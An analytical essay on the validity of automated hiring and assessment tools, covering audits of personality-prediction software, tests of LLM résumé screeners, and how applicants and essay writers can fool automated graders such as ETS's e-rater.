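For Humantic AI, the entry for origins does suggest a test. If personality is stable and the tool measures it, the tool's scores should be stable too. Rhea, Markey and colleagues, including Sloane, used this reasoning in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022) to audit Humantic AI and a similar product, Crystal. They ran their experiments between November 2020 and September 2021, so the results describe the products as they were then.

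Humantic AI and Crystal both scored people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a commercial personality test called DiSC. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five traits. Humantic AI's vendor claimed 80% to 100% accuracy. Crystal's vendor claimed 80%, based on comparisons with verified profiles and on users' ratings and endorsements. Neither vendor gave further details of its methods or results. According to DiSC's website, its scores were "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

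Rhea and colleagues did not argue about whether personality is a meaningful construct or whether it predicts good work. They tested three premises that the vendors themselves relied on:

- *File format does not matter.* An applicant who saves the same résumé in another format has not changed personality.
- *A résumé and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable.* Both products let employers rank people scored from one against people scored from the other.
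- *Scores last.* Neither vendor said how long a score remained usable, so an employer could compare one from spring with one from autumn.

The auditors recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. They compared pairs of scores for the same people using rank correlations, which equal 1 when both sets of scores rank everyone in the same order. They took their standard from a well-known textbook, according to which a test used for decisions about individuals needs a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. Each range below runs from the least stable trait to the most stable.

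| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé in two file formats | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same résumé, about a month apart | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The premise that a résumé and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable failed badly for both products. If the scores roughly followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that switching from résumés to LinkedIn profiles reversed the order of about 42 in every 100 pairs of applicants, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

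Changing the file format affected scores less. By the same calculation, Crystal's lowest correlation of 0.82 would reverse the order of about 19 in 100 pairs of applicants, which is still a lot for a change unrelated to the applicant. When Crystal received a PDF instead of plain text, two people's steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60, and two other people's fell by about half. Humantic AI's scores changed much less, but it was tested with PDF and Word files, which may be an easier test.

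Humantic AI's figures probably overstate how well its scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles agree. The auditors found that when a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, the software took information from the LinkedIn profile. It also stored the email address, so a later page containing only that address would produce the same personality scores. Of the 84 résumés in the comparison, 57 mentioned LinkedIn. Among the other 27, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, so the two sets of scores had little or no relationship.

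### Why instability counts against a tool and stability does not count for it

Two measures of the same thing cannot both be accurate if they disagree. If two scores each correlate 0.9 with any trait, they must correlate at least 0.62 with each other (2 × 0.9² − 1). Crystal's scores from résumés never correlated more than 0.53 with its scores from LinkedIn profiles, so for every trait at least one of the two sets correlated less than 0.9 with the trait. The two sets correlated 0.23 for dominance, so they cannot both have correlated more than 0.79 with that trait. If they were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, each correlated only about 0.48 with it.

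Crystal's scores might still have been accurate for one of the two sources, perhaps résumés but not LinkedIn profiles. But an employer could not know which source to trust, and the vendor's premise that the two were interchangeable would be false either way.

Stability is much weaker evidence, as with the faulty bathroom scale. A tool that scored applicants by the number of letters in their names would give the same scores every time without measuring personality. Crystal's identical scores after a month show only that the software had not changed and did not involve chance.

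One weakness of the audit is that people edit their LinkedIn profiles, so part of the change in scores over 7 to 10 months may reflect new text rather than a fault in the software. Several of the Humantic AI comparisons also used scores produced four months apart. The most convincing result is the disagreement between Crystal's scores for résumés and for LinkedIn profiles, because both were produced on the same day. Another weakness is that the students were fairly alike, and reliability is lower in a group whose members differ little. A more varied group might have produced higher correlations, but employers usually have to choose between similar applicants.

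### Résumé pairs with a known answer

A stable tool may still pick the wrong people. The obvious check is to see how the people it picks perform in the job, but auditors seldom have job performance records, and employers have them only for the people they hired. Comparing the tool's choices with recruiters' choices is not a good substitute, because recruiters make mistakes and have their own prejudices.

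Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoid the problem by inventing the applicants. They test general-purpose language models, which they suspect many employers use for screening without adapting them. Their method relies on the rules that an applicant who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should rank higher, and that two applicants with the same relevant qualifications should rank equally.

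The test used 186 real job advertisements. For each one, an AI model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. It then wrote a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger version by adding one to three preferred ones. To make equal pairs, it reworded a résumé without changing the qualifications and added signs of race and gender, such as a name or an award from an association for one group. The screening model could choose either applicant or mark them as equal.

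These are the results for five of the nine models. A range means that two different AI models wrote the résumés. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Screening model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Recognised equal applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
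| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but an auditor can repeat the test with new models and new advertisements. New advertisements also make it unlikely that a model saw the answers in training.

A test needs both equally and unequally qualified pairs of applicants, because a model that called every pair equal would get all the equal pairs right and all the unequal ones wrong. Llama 3.3 70B tended to call pairs equal. When only one qualification differed, it found the better applicant less often than a coin toss would. But in 94% of its errors it called unequal applicants equal, which an employer could handle by having a person look at both résumés. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always picked one applicant, and in about two thirds of its errors on unequal pairs it picked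 the weaker one.

When applicants were equal and their race and gender were explicit, the models wrongly preferred white men 14% of the time and other groups an average of 24% of the time. Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have overcorrected. The signs of race and gender they used may also have contributed, because an award from an association of white professionals would be unusual, and a model might react to that rather than to the applicant's race.

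The biggest limitation is that the rules cover only easy comparisons. Most real choices are between a person with more experience and one with a better degree, and the rules do not rank such a pair. The test therefore works best for rejecting screeners that often miss an extra qualification, since they are unlikely to handle harder choices well. A screener that always notices the extra qualification may still handle those choices badly. Real résumés are also messier. When Castleman and colleagues built pairs using anonymised résumés from Reddit, the models chose the better applicant 9 percentage points less often on average.

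The method also treats everything in a résumé as true, because an invented applicant has exactly the qualifications on the page. A screener could read every résumé perfectly and still recommend the applicants who exaggerate most.

### How people behave when they think an AI is assessing them

Applicants also adjust what they say to suit whoever will judge it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believed an AI was assessing them, apparently because they expected it to value analytical people.

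In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated their approach to a task on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI assessor gave themselves an average of 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuition, while those who expected a human gave themselves 5.59 and 4.82. Another study had real consequences, since the result decided who could join a pool of paid research participants. People ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least accurate as descriptions of themselves. If they had no preference for either kind, the ranks of the four analytical attributes would add up to 18 on average. The median total was 18 under human assessment and 16 under assessment by an algorithm, a small but fairly clear shift towards the analytical attributes.

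These studies show that people change their answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. Goergen and colleagues therefore asked a third group to describe themselves without mentioning any assessment. This group rated its analytical thinking at 5.42 on average, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Both kinds of assessment seem to raise the ratings, and AI assessment raises them more. The third group's answers are also self-reports, so they provide a baseline but may not be accurate.

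As with exaggeration, the ranking of applicants becomes less accurate only if some people shift more than others, and some probably do. The effect was stronger among younger people, and it may also depend on personality and occupation. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if a company accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This figure overstates the effect of the AI, because some people will cross any threshold by answering a little differently the second time. A better estimate would subtract the people who would get the job only under human assessment.

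People who change their answers when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them are not necessarily being dishonest. Someone who is both careful and imaginative may simply choose which quality to mention. But if a vendor tests a questionnaire on people who expect a human reader and then sells it as an AI assessment, the vendor is making the hidden assumption that people answer the same way in both cases.

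Employers may be able to reduce applicants' tendency to present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI assessor. In one study, participants had to write down why an algorithm might also be able to consider emotions and intuition. They then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor, so the instruction overcorrected. Telling applicants that an AI would do the first round and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

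### When an AI writes the application

A tailored cover letter used to be evidence of ability partly because it took work. Suppose a good letter raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $10. A strong programmer quickly sees what the job needs and can write the letter in $6 worth of time, while a weak one would need $15 worth. Only the strong programmer will write one, so an employer can learn something from the letter even if its contents are unremarkable. Economists call such a letter a costly signal. If an AI model can write the letter for a few cents, both programmers will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

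Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers send a short proposal and a price. Information beyond the price is valuable there because employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how well each proposal for a coding job fitted the advertisement, and click data to estimate how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

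Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, a substantial advantage when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Once these models were common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

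The assumption behind reading cover letters had been roughly true, and it became false without any employer changing how they hired. If someone had checked the validity of cover letters in 2021, the result would no longer have been correct by 2024.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if written proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of the market before language models, not from observed changes in hiring. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' prices and effort, then removed the proposals from the model. The direction of the changes is believable, but their exact size depends on the model being right.

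*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a second study of the same website, found that access to the AI writing tool made workers' letters more tailored and brought them more replies from employers. Weaker writers' letters improved most. Employers began to rely less on letters and more on workers' records on the website. The study found no evidence that wages or the overall rate at which workers and jobs were matched had changed.

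The number of jobs filled does not show who filled them. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the hiring rate fell by only 1.5%, but the mix of people hired changed a great deal. They also estimate that the other things employers can see about a worker, including reputation on the website, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, past records are a poor replacement for the letters.

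Better letters do not always help the applicant. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models again improved weak applicants' letters most, but the applicants did not get more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. They can only do this if they recognise such letters, which is likely to get harder.

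The company hiring Python programmers can still watch applicants write a program to see who is doing the work. It then has to decide whether to let them use an AI assistant, which depends on how its own programmers work.

### Attributes that may not belong to one person

Critics of hiring tools also question what psychological tests usually assume: that a person has one true level of an attribute, that a number can represent it, and that any variation between occasions is error. This deeper objection would apply even if every applicant were honest and every score were stable. The assumptions are reasonable for typing speed but less so for teamwork or creativity, which may depend on the job and the people involved.

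A programmer may be an excellent colleague in a team of three and say almost nothing in a team of thirty. A teamwork score of 5 out of 10 would be wrong for both teams. If the tool scores her 8 one time and 2 another, an auditor may call it unreliable, although each score could be right for a different setting. On this view, an employer should talk to her about how she has worked with others and what the new job involves, so that they can agree on what "teamwork" means there. Scoring her also takes away her chance to explain herself, which the critics regard as a matter of dignity as well as accuracy.

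This does not rescue the two personality tools. Someone's behaviour may vary with her colleagues, but not with the file format of her résumé.

There is also a good case for standardised assessment. When all applicants answer the same questions and are marked by the same rules, an employer can compare the applicants, and an outsider can check the rules for errors and bias. A conversation gives interviewers more room to favour people like themselves, and they may never notice. It also shows how people behave in just one unusual setting, in which some good colleagues perform badly. An employer with 500 applicants cannot have a long conversation with each one.

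Part of the disagreement disappears if the employer defines the attribute more narrowly. "Teamwork" may have no single value, but "explains a fault clearly to another programmer who is working remotely" probably does, and the employer can set a task to test it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a tool that gives one teamwork score for every kind of job than against a test that reproduces part of a particular job. Employers will still want to know some things that can't be defined narrowly, and for those they need to talk to people.

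### What the law requires

Laws on hiring tools address bias much more than validity. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools and requires employers to tell applicants about them. A bias audit doesn't measure validity, although Castleman and colleagues describe the law as requiring auditors to measure that too. An employer could comply while using a tool that chose people at random, since random choice treats groups equally on average.

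Under American federal law, employers have traditionally had to defend a hiring test's validity only after a difference between groups has appeared. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, centre on *disparate impact*, where a practice harms a protected group more than others. Employers are expected to show that a test is related to the job if it has this effect, but generally not if it is equally useless for everybody. Rhea and colleagues warn that auditors who base their scope on such laws are likely to miss important risks.

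The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring validity. It classes hiring tools as high-risk and requires such systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. However, a tool can be accurate without measuring the right thing. Software trained to predict which applicants managers chose in the past can do so very well even if the managers chose badly. These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a July amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

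Disclosure rules may affect validity. Telling applicants about an AI assessor respects their interests, but it also led participants in Goergen and colleagues' studies to describe themselves differently. A vendor that tested its tool on people unaware of the AI would need to retest it on people who know about it.

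## Automated graders and the assumption of good faith

Software that learns from managers' past choices also copies their mistakes. An *automated grader*, software that marks written answers, can have the same problem, because developers usually build it to reproduce marks that people gave. Researchers have been grading essays this way since 1966 and have learned a good deal about how it fails.

### From an essay to a mark

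The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Since 2008 it has used a program called e-rater to help mark the essays. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS studies, e-rater converts an essay into 11 numbers, called features. Nine describe the writing, including its grammar, organisation and vocabulary, and two compare the essay's words with those in other essays on the same question. ETS takes essays that people have already marked and finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the human marks. It then uses the same weights to calculate the mark for a new essay.

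A much cruder grader, with invented weights, might use this formula:

mark = 2 + 0.006 × words − 0.2 × errors

A 500-word essay with five errors scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If the writer pastes in a second copy of the essay, the document has 1,000 words and ten errors and scores 2 + 6 − 2 = 6. The formula could still fit thousands of ordinary essays well, because hardly anyone submits an essay duplicated in this way.

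A language model can grade without a list of features. It receives the question, the answer and usually a description of what deserves each mark, and it produces a mark, often with an explanation. This is quicker to set up, but nobody can look up which qualities of an answer raise its mark.

Both kinds of grader rely on three assumptions:

- *Good faith:* the writer tried to answer the question, and did not just produce whatever raises the mark.
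- *Features that accompany quality:* answers with the features that the grader rewards are generally better answers.
- *Correct human marks:* the people whose marks the developers used, to train the grader or to check it, judged the answers well.

The second assumption depends on the first. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, note a natural link between writing well under time pressure and writing a lot. Length is therefore a reasonable sign of skill among people who are trying to write a good essay, but it stops being one when writers add words to get a higher mark.

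### Inviting experts to fool e-rater

ETS tested the good-faith assumption by asking people to violate it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They gave the participants a description of e-rater that included the cue words it looked for. They asked each participant to write two essays on each of two questions, one that e-rater would mark too high and one that it would mark too low. Two trained readers who did not know what the writers intended marked the essays on the same 1-to-6 scale as e-rater.

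Wendler and Bridgeman give the results for the 63 essays that came back. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, eight of them by two points or more. Only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low did, so part of the writers' success may be that e-rater tended to score these odd essays high in general. But the biggest errors had an obvious cause. Some writers had repeated paragraphs several times, sometimes with a few words changed. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

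An earlier study by the same researchers, with about 1,700 prospective graduate students, shows how e-rater did on ordinary GRE essays:

| Marks within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays by the invited writers |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

When writers stopped cooperating, the human readers still mostly agreed with each other, but e-rater's agreement with them fell sharply. The 93% agreement on ordinary essays therefore depended partly on the students' cooperation. The experiment can't show how often real candidates try such tricks, and few of them would have had a description of the software from its makers.

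### Screening out essays written in bad faith

ETS responded with filters that send an essay to a person if it repeats text or has little to do with the question. It then had to add filters as new tricks appeared. The Babel Generator is a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Its essay on snow and holidays includes the claim that "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian".

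Cahill and colleagues, who were mostly at ETS, generated 106,239 Babel essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate Babel essays from real ones, using e-rater's own features, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 essays not used in training. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to look for false alarms. They report 76 flagged essays in their summary, though their detailed counts add up to 90. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or less.

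Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replies that the classifier "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use the generator during a test. He has a point, and the classifier's perfect record is less impressive given that the vocabulary scores of Babel essays and real essays did not overlap at all. It recognises the output of one program, and a candidate who mixes memorised phrases with some sensible sentences would write a quite different essay. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they also tried a more general measure of how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. Babel essays scored lower than real essays on it for all five writing tasks, but for one task the scores overlapped considerably.

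Language models have since changed how candidates can act in bad faith. *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments*, a 2023 paper, notes that five years earlier even untrained readers could easily recognise machine-written essays. An essay from a current model is usually coherent and relevant, so the text may deserve a high mark, but that mark does not show that the candidate can write. Detectors may help, and many have high reported accuracy. But Zu, Fauss and Li (2025), in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, point out that real candidates may use a different model from the ones that produced a detector's training essays. Better marking would not solve the problem of authorship, but supervising the test might.

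### Language models as graders

Developers often report how frequently a language model's marks match a person's, but a high percentage can be empty. Suppose a teacher passes 90 of 100 answers. A grader that passes everything will agree with her 90% of the time without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two markers, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

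The grader that passes everything gets (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1 = 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Gurram that compared several automatic graders with people. Two human markers agreed with a kappa of 0.835, while the kappa between a person and GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, was 0.567. A panel of three models did worse, at 0.432, so adding judges is not a reliable remedy. Checking whether the answer contained the expected words did hardly better than chance, at 0.049.

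In a small test in Caban's own paper, three newer models from different companies read 55 papers on AI evaluation and recorded which statistic of agreement between markers, if any, each paper used. Each model did this five times and gave the same answer in 95% to 100% of cases. The models were much less reliable at judging whether the statistic suited the study. Agreement among the three models and Caban, corrected for chance, was 0.54 on that question, compared with 0.83 on which statistic was used. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper.

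Consistency was a poor guide to which model to trust. On the factual question, the Qwen model gave the same answer on repeated runs slightly more often than the Nemotron model (98% against 95%), but its answers agreed less with Caban's (0.75 against 0.87). Caban's answers could also be wrong, but the answers to this question were printed in the papers. Marking an essay is more like the harder question, because the grader has to supply part of the standard. Caban cites research which found that models scored open-ended text so inconsistently that, in the worst case, the ratings were almost arbitrary.

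Repeating an identical request is also an easier test than changing something irrelevant, such as the writer's dialect. In another study that Caban cites, language models judged whether text in 60 language varieties was toxic. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and their agreement with people varied systematically between dialects. A developer who compared the models only with each other would have missed most of this.

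Polished writing is also likely to cause grading errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity". Suppose a trial tests whether an AI assistant helps junior doctors diagnose patients, and a grader marks their written reports. If the assistant only makes the reports longer and smoother, and the grader gives such reports higher marks, the trial will show an improvement in diagnosis that did not happen. Language models can also give higher scores to text from their own model family. According to Caban, this distorts rankings of AI systems enough to justify using graders from at least two companies.

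### Do errors multiply?

Caban's main claim, published in August, concerns tests in which AI does several jobs at once. One model may write the tasks, another may play the customer whom the tested system has to help, and a third may judge the result. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that the validity of the whole test is at most their product:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what the test is supposed to measure, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42).

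The paper does not test this. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a theorem, and does not calculate the product for any real benchmark. The closest case is τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service systems. V₁ is 0.62, because a system that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. V₂ is 0.88 when the simulated customers stand in for speakers of standard American English, and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. V₃ is missing because a fixed rule marks the tasks and there is no second marker to compare it with. The V₂ figures come from the retail tasks, so V₁ and V₂ describe different parts of the benchmark.

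The formula can also fail as an upper limit. Suppose one stage spoils 20 tasks out of 100 and another also spoils 20. If they are the same 20 tasks, 80 good tasks remain, more than the 64 that the product allows. Caban argues that faults shared between stages make the result worse than the product. That may often be true, but shared faults can also make it better, as in this example. The three numbers are also different kinds of quantity; a kappa of 0.75, for instance, does not mean that 75% of the information has survived.

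It is still reasonable to expect a test with three doubtful stages to be worse than a test with one. The survey of papers gives some reason for concern, since 26 of the 55 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

### When people and software reward the same thing

Supporters of automated essay marking first defended it by showing that its marks closely matched those of human graders. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, says that this proved insufficient. In an invented example, the software gives one mark for every 100 words and ignores everything else. The human marker, also impressed by length, starts from the same number but adds a mark for a sound argument or subtracts one for a weak argument. Their marks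 never differ by more than one, even though the software does not assess the argument.

| Essay | Words | Argument | Human mark | Software's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Weak | 5 | 6 |
| B | 500 | Sound | 6 | 5 |
| C | 400 | Weak | 3 | 4 |
| D | 300 | Sound | 4 | 3 |
| E | 200 | Weak | 1 | 2 |
| F | 100 | Sound | 2 | 1 |

The software gives weak arguments an average of 4 and sound ones an average of 3, the reverse of the human averages, even though the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.83 and never differ by more than a point. If all six essays had 300 words, the software would give each of them a 3. Its correlation with the human marks would disappear, but the marks would still be within a point of each other.

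Two human markers with the same habits would agree perfectly, so agreement between people does not show that length deserves so much weight. Software can also match a person better than another person does without judging essays better. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.74, software that captured exactly what they have in common, which may include a tendency to overrate long essays, would correlate at √0.74, or 0.86, with each of them.

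Something like this may affect real marks. On one type of GRE essay, two human markers' scores had a correlation of 0.74, while scores from e-rater without its two content features had a correlation of 0.79 with a human marker's. Adding the content features raised this only to 0.80. The researchers, whose study is in Wendler and Bridgeman, concluded that human markers had not given content much weight. That goes a little far, because the content features only compare vocabulary. They would not detect a marker who rewards good reasoning, and people who reason well may also write well. On the other type of essay, which asks candidates to criticise an argument, adding the content features raised the correlation slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79.

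Human markers judge more than length, though. ETS found that e-rater gave long essays more credit than human markers did and penalised grammatical errors too lightly. It scored candidates from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human markers did, but did not do so for candidates from Taiwan.

### Better evidence than agreement

Developers can learn more from answers whose quality they know in advance, such as the repeated paragraphs and the Babel essays, which nobody doubts are bad. Such answers can also expose the flaws in a simple grading rule. Caban gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. The rule is perfectly reliable, but it will also accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

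Another method is to change one thing in an answer and see whether the mark moves as it should. Applied to the crude formula for words and errors, it gives these results:

| Change to the essay | What the mark should do | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Paste in one paragraph a second time | Stay the same or fall | Usually rises |
| Put the paragraphs in random order | Fall | Stays the same |
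| Replace a weak argument with a sound one of equal length | Rise | Stays the same |
| Change American spellings to British ones | Stay the same | Falls, if the software counts them as errors |

Whoever designs the change has to be right about how it affects quality. In an experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of e-rater's marks did not change. But random synonyms often fit badly, so some of the essays whose marks stayed the same probably deserved a lower one.

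The third kind of evidence is performance on a different task. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, compared GRE essay marks with the students' other writing. These are some of the correlations:

| Compared with | One human reader | e-rater | One reader and e-rater | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, marked by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
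| The same coursework, marked by professors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Human readers have a clear advantage over e-rater only in the first row, where trained essay readers also marked the coursework. They may have looked for the same things in the coursework and the test essays, which could explain part of the advantage. Professors' marks are more independent, and e-rater's scores matched them about as well as a human reader's did. Neither matched them closely, perhaps because professors mark by different standards or because half an hour under exam conditions is a poor sample of someone's writing. The coursework was also written before the test, so these results don't show how well either set of scores predicts later work.

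### The case for automated grading

The last table also supports the defence of automated grading, since adding e-rater to one human reader recovered much of the benefit of a second reader at little cost. Human markers are a weaker standard than people tend to assume. In the experiment with the invited writers, the two trained readers gave exactly the same mark only 52% of the time. Markers also change their standards over time, which ETS (2013) calls rater drift, so a candidate's mark may depend on when somebody read the essay. A fixed program applies the same rule to every essay. ETS adds that little published research explains how human markers reach their judgements. This lack of research weakens the case for preferring human markers, but also the case for software that imitates them.

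Employers have reported similar benefits. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023) present six studies from working hiring systems and conclude that software can score applicants' written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as people, often with better validity. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell assessments, and in at least one study "accurately" means close to the ratings of human experts. But the comparison with people is still relevant to employers, who without the software may have nobody to read long answers and use multiple choice instead.

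Software is also easier to test than a human marker. A researcher can submit the same essay a thousand times with one change each time, while a human would soon recognise it. Most of the faults described here came to light because this kind of testing takes little effort.

ETS's solution for the GRE, as Wendler and Bridgeman described it in 2014, was to use e-rater only as a check. One person marks each essay. If e-rater's mark is close enough, the human mark stands. If not, a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. When only e-rater marks an essay too highly, ETS has to arrange an extra reading, but the candidate gains nothing. The check misses essays that both e-rater and the first reader mark too highly, such as long, fluent ones that say very little, because no one reads an essay again once the marks agree. ETS could look for these by sending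 a random sample of the agreed essays to a second reader told to judge only the argument.
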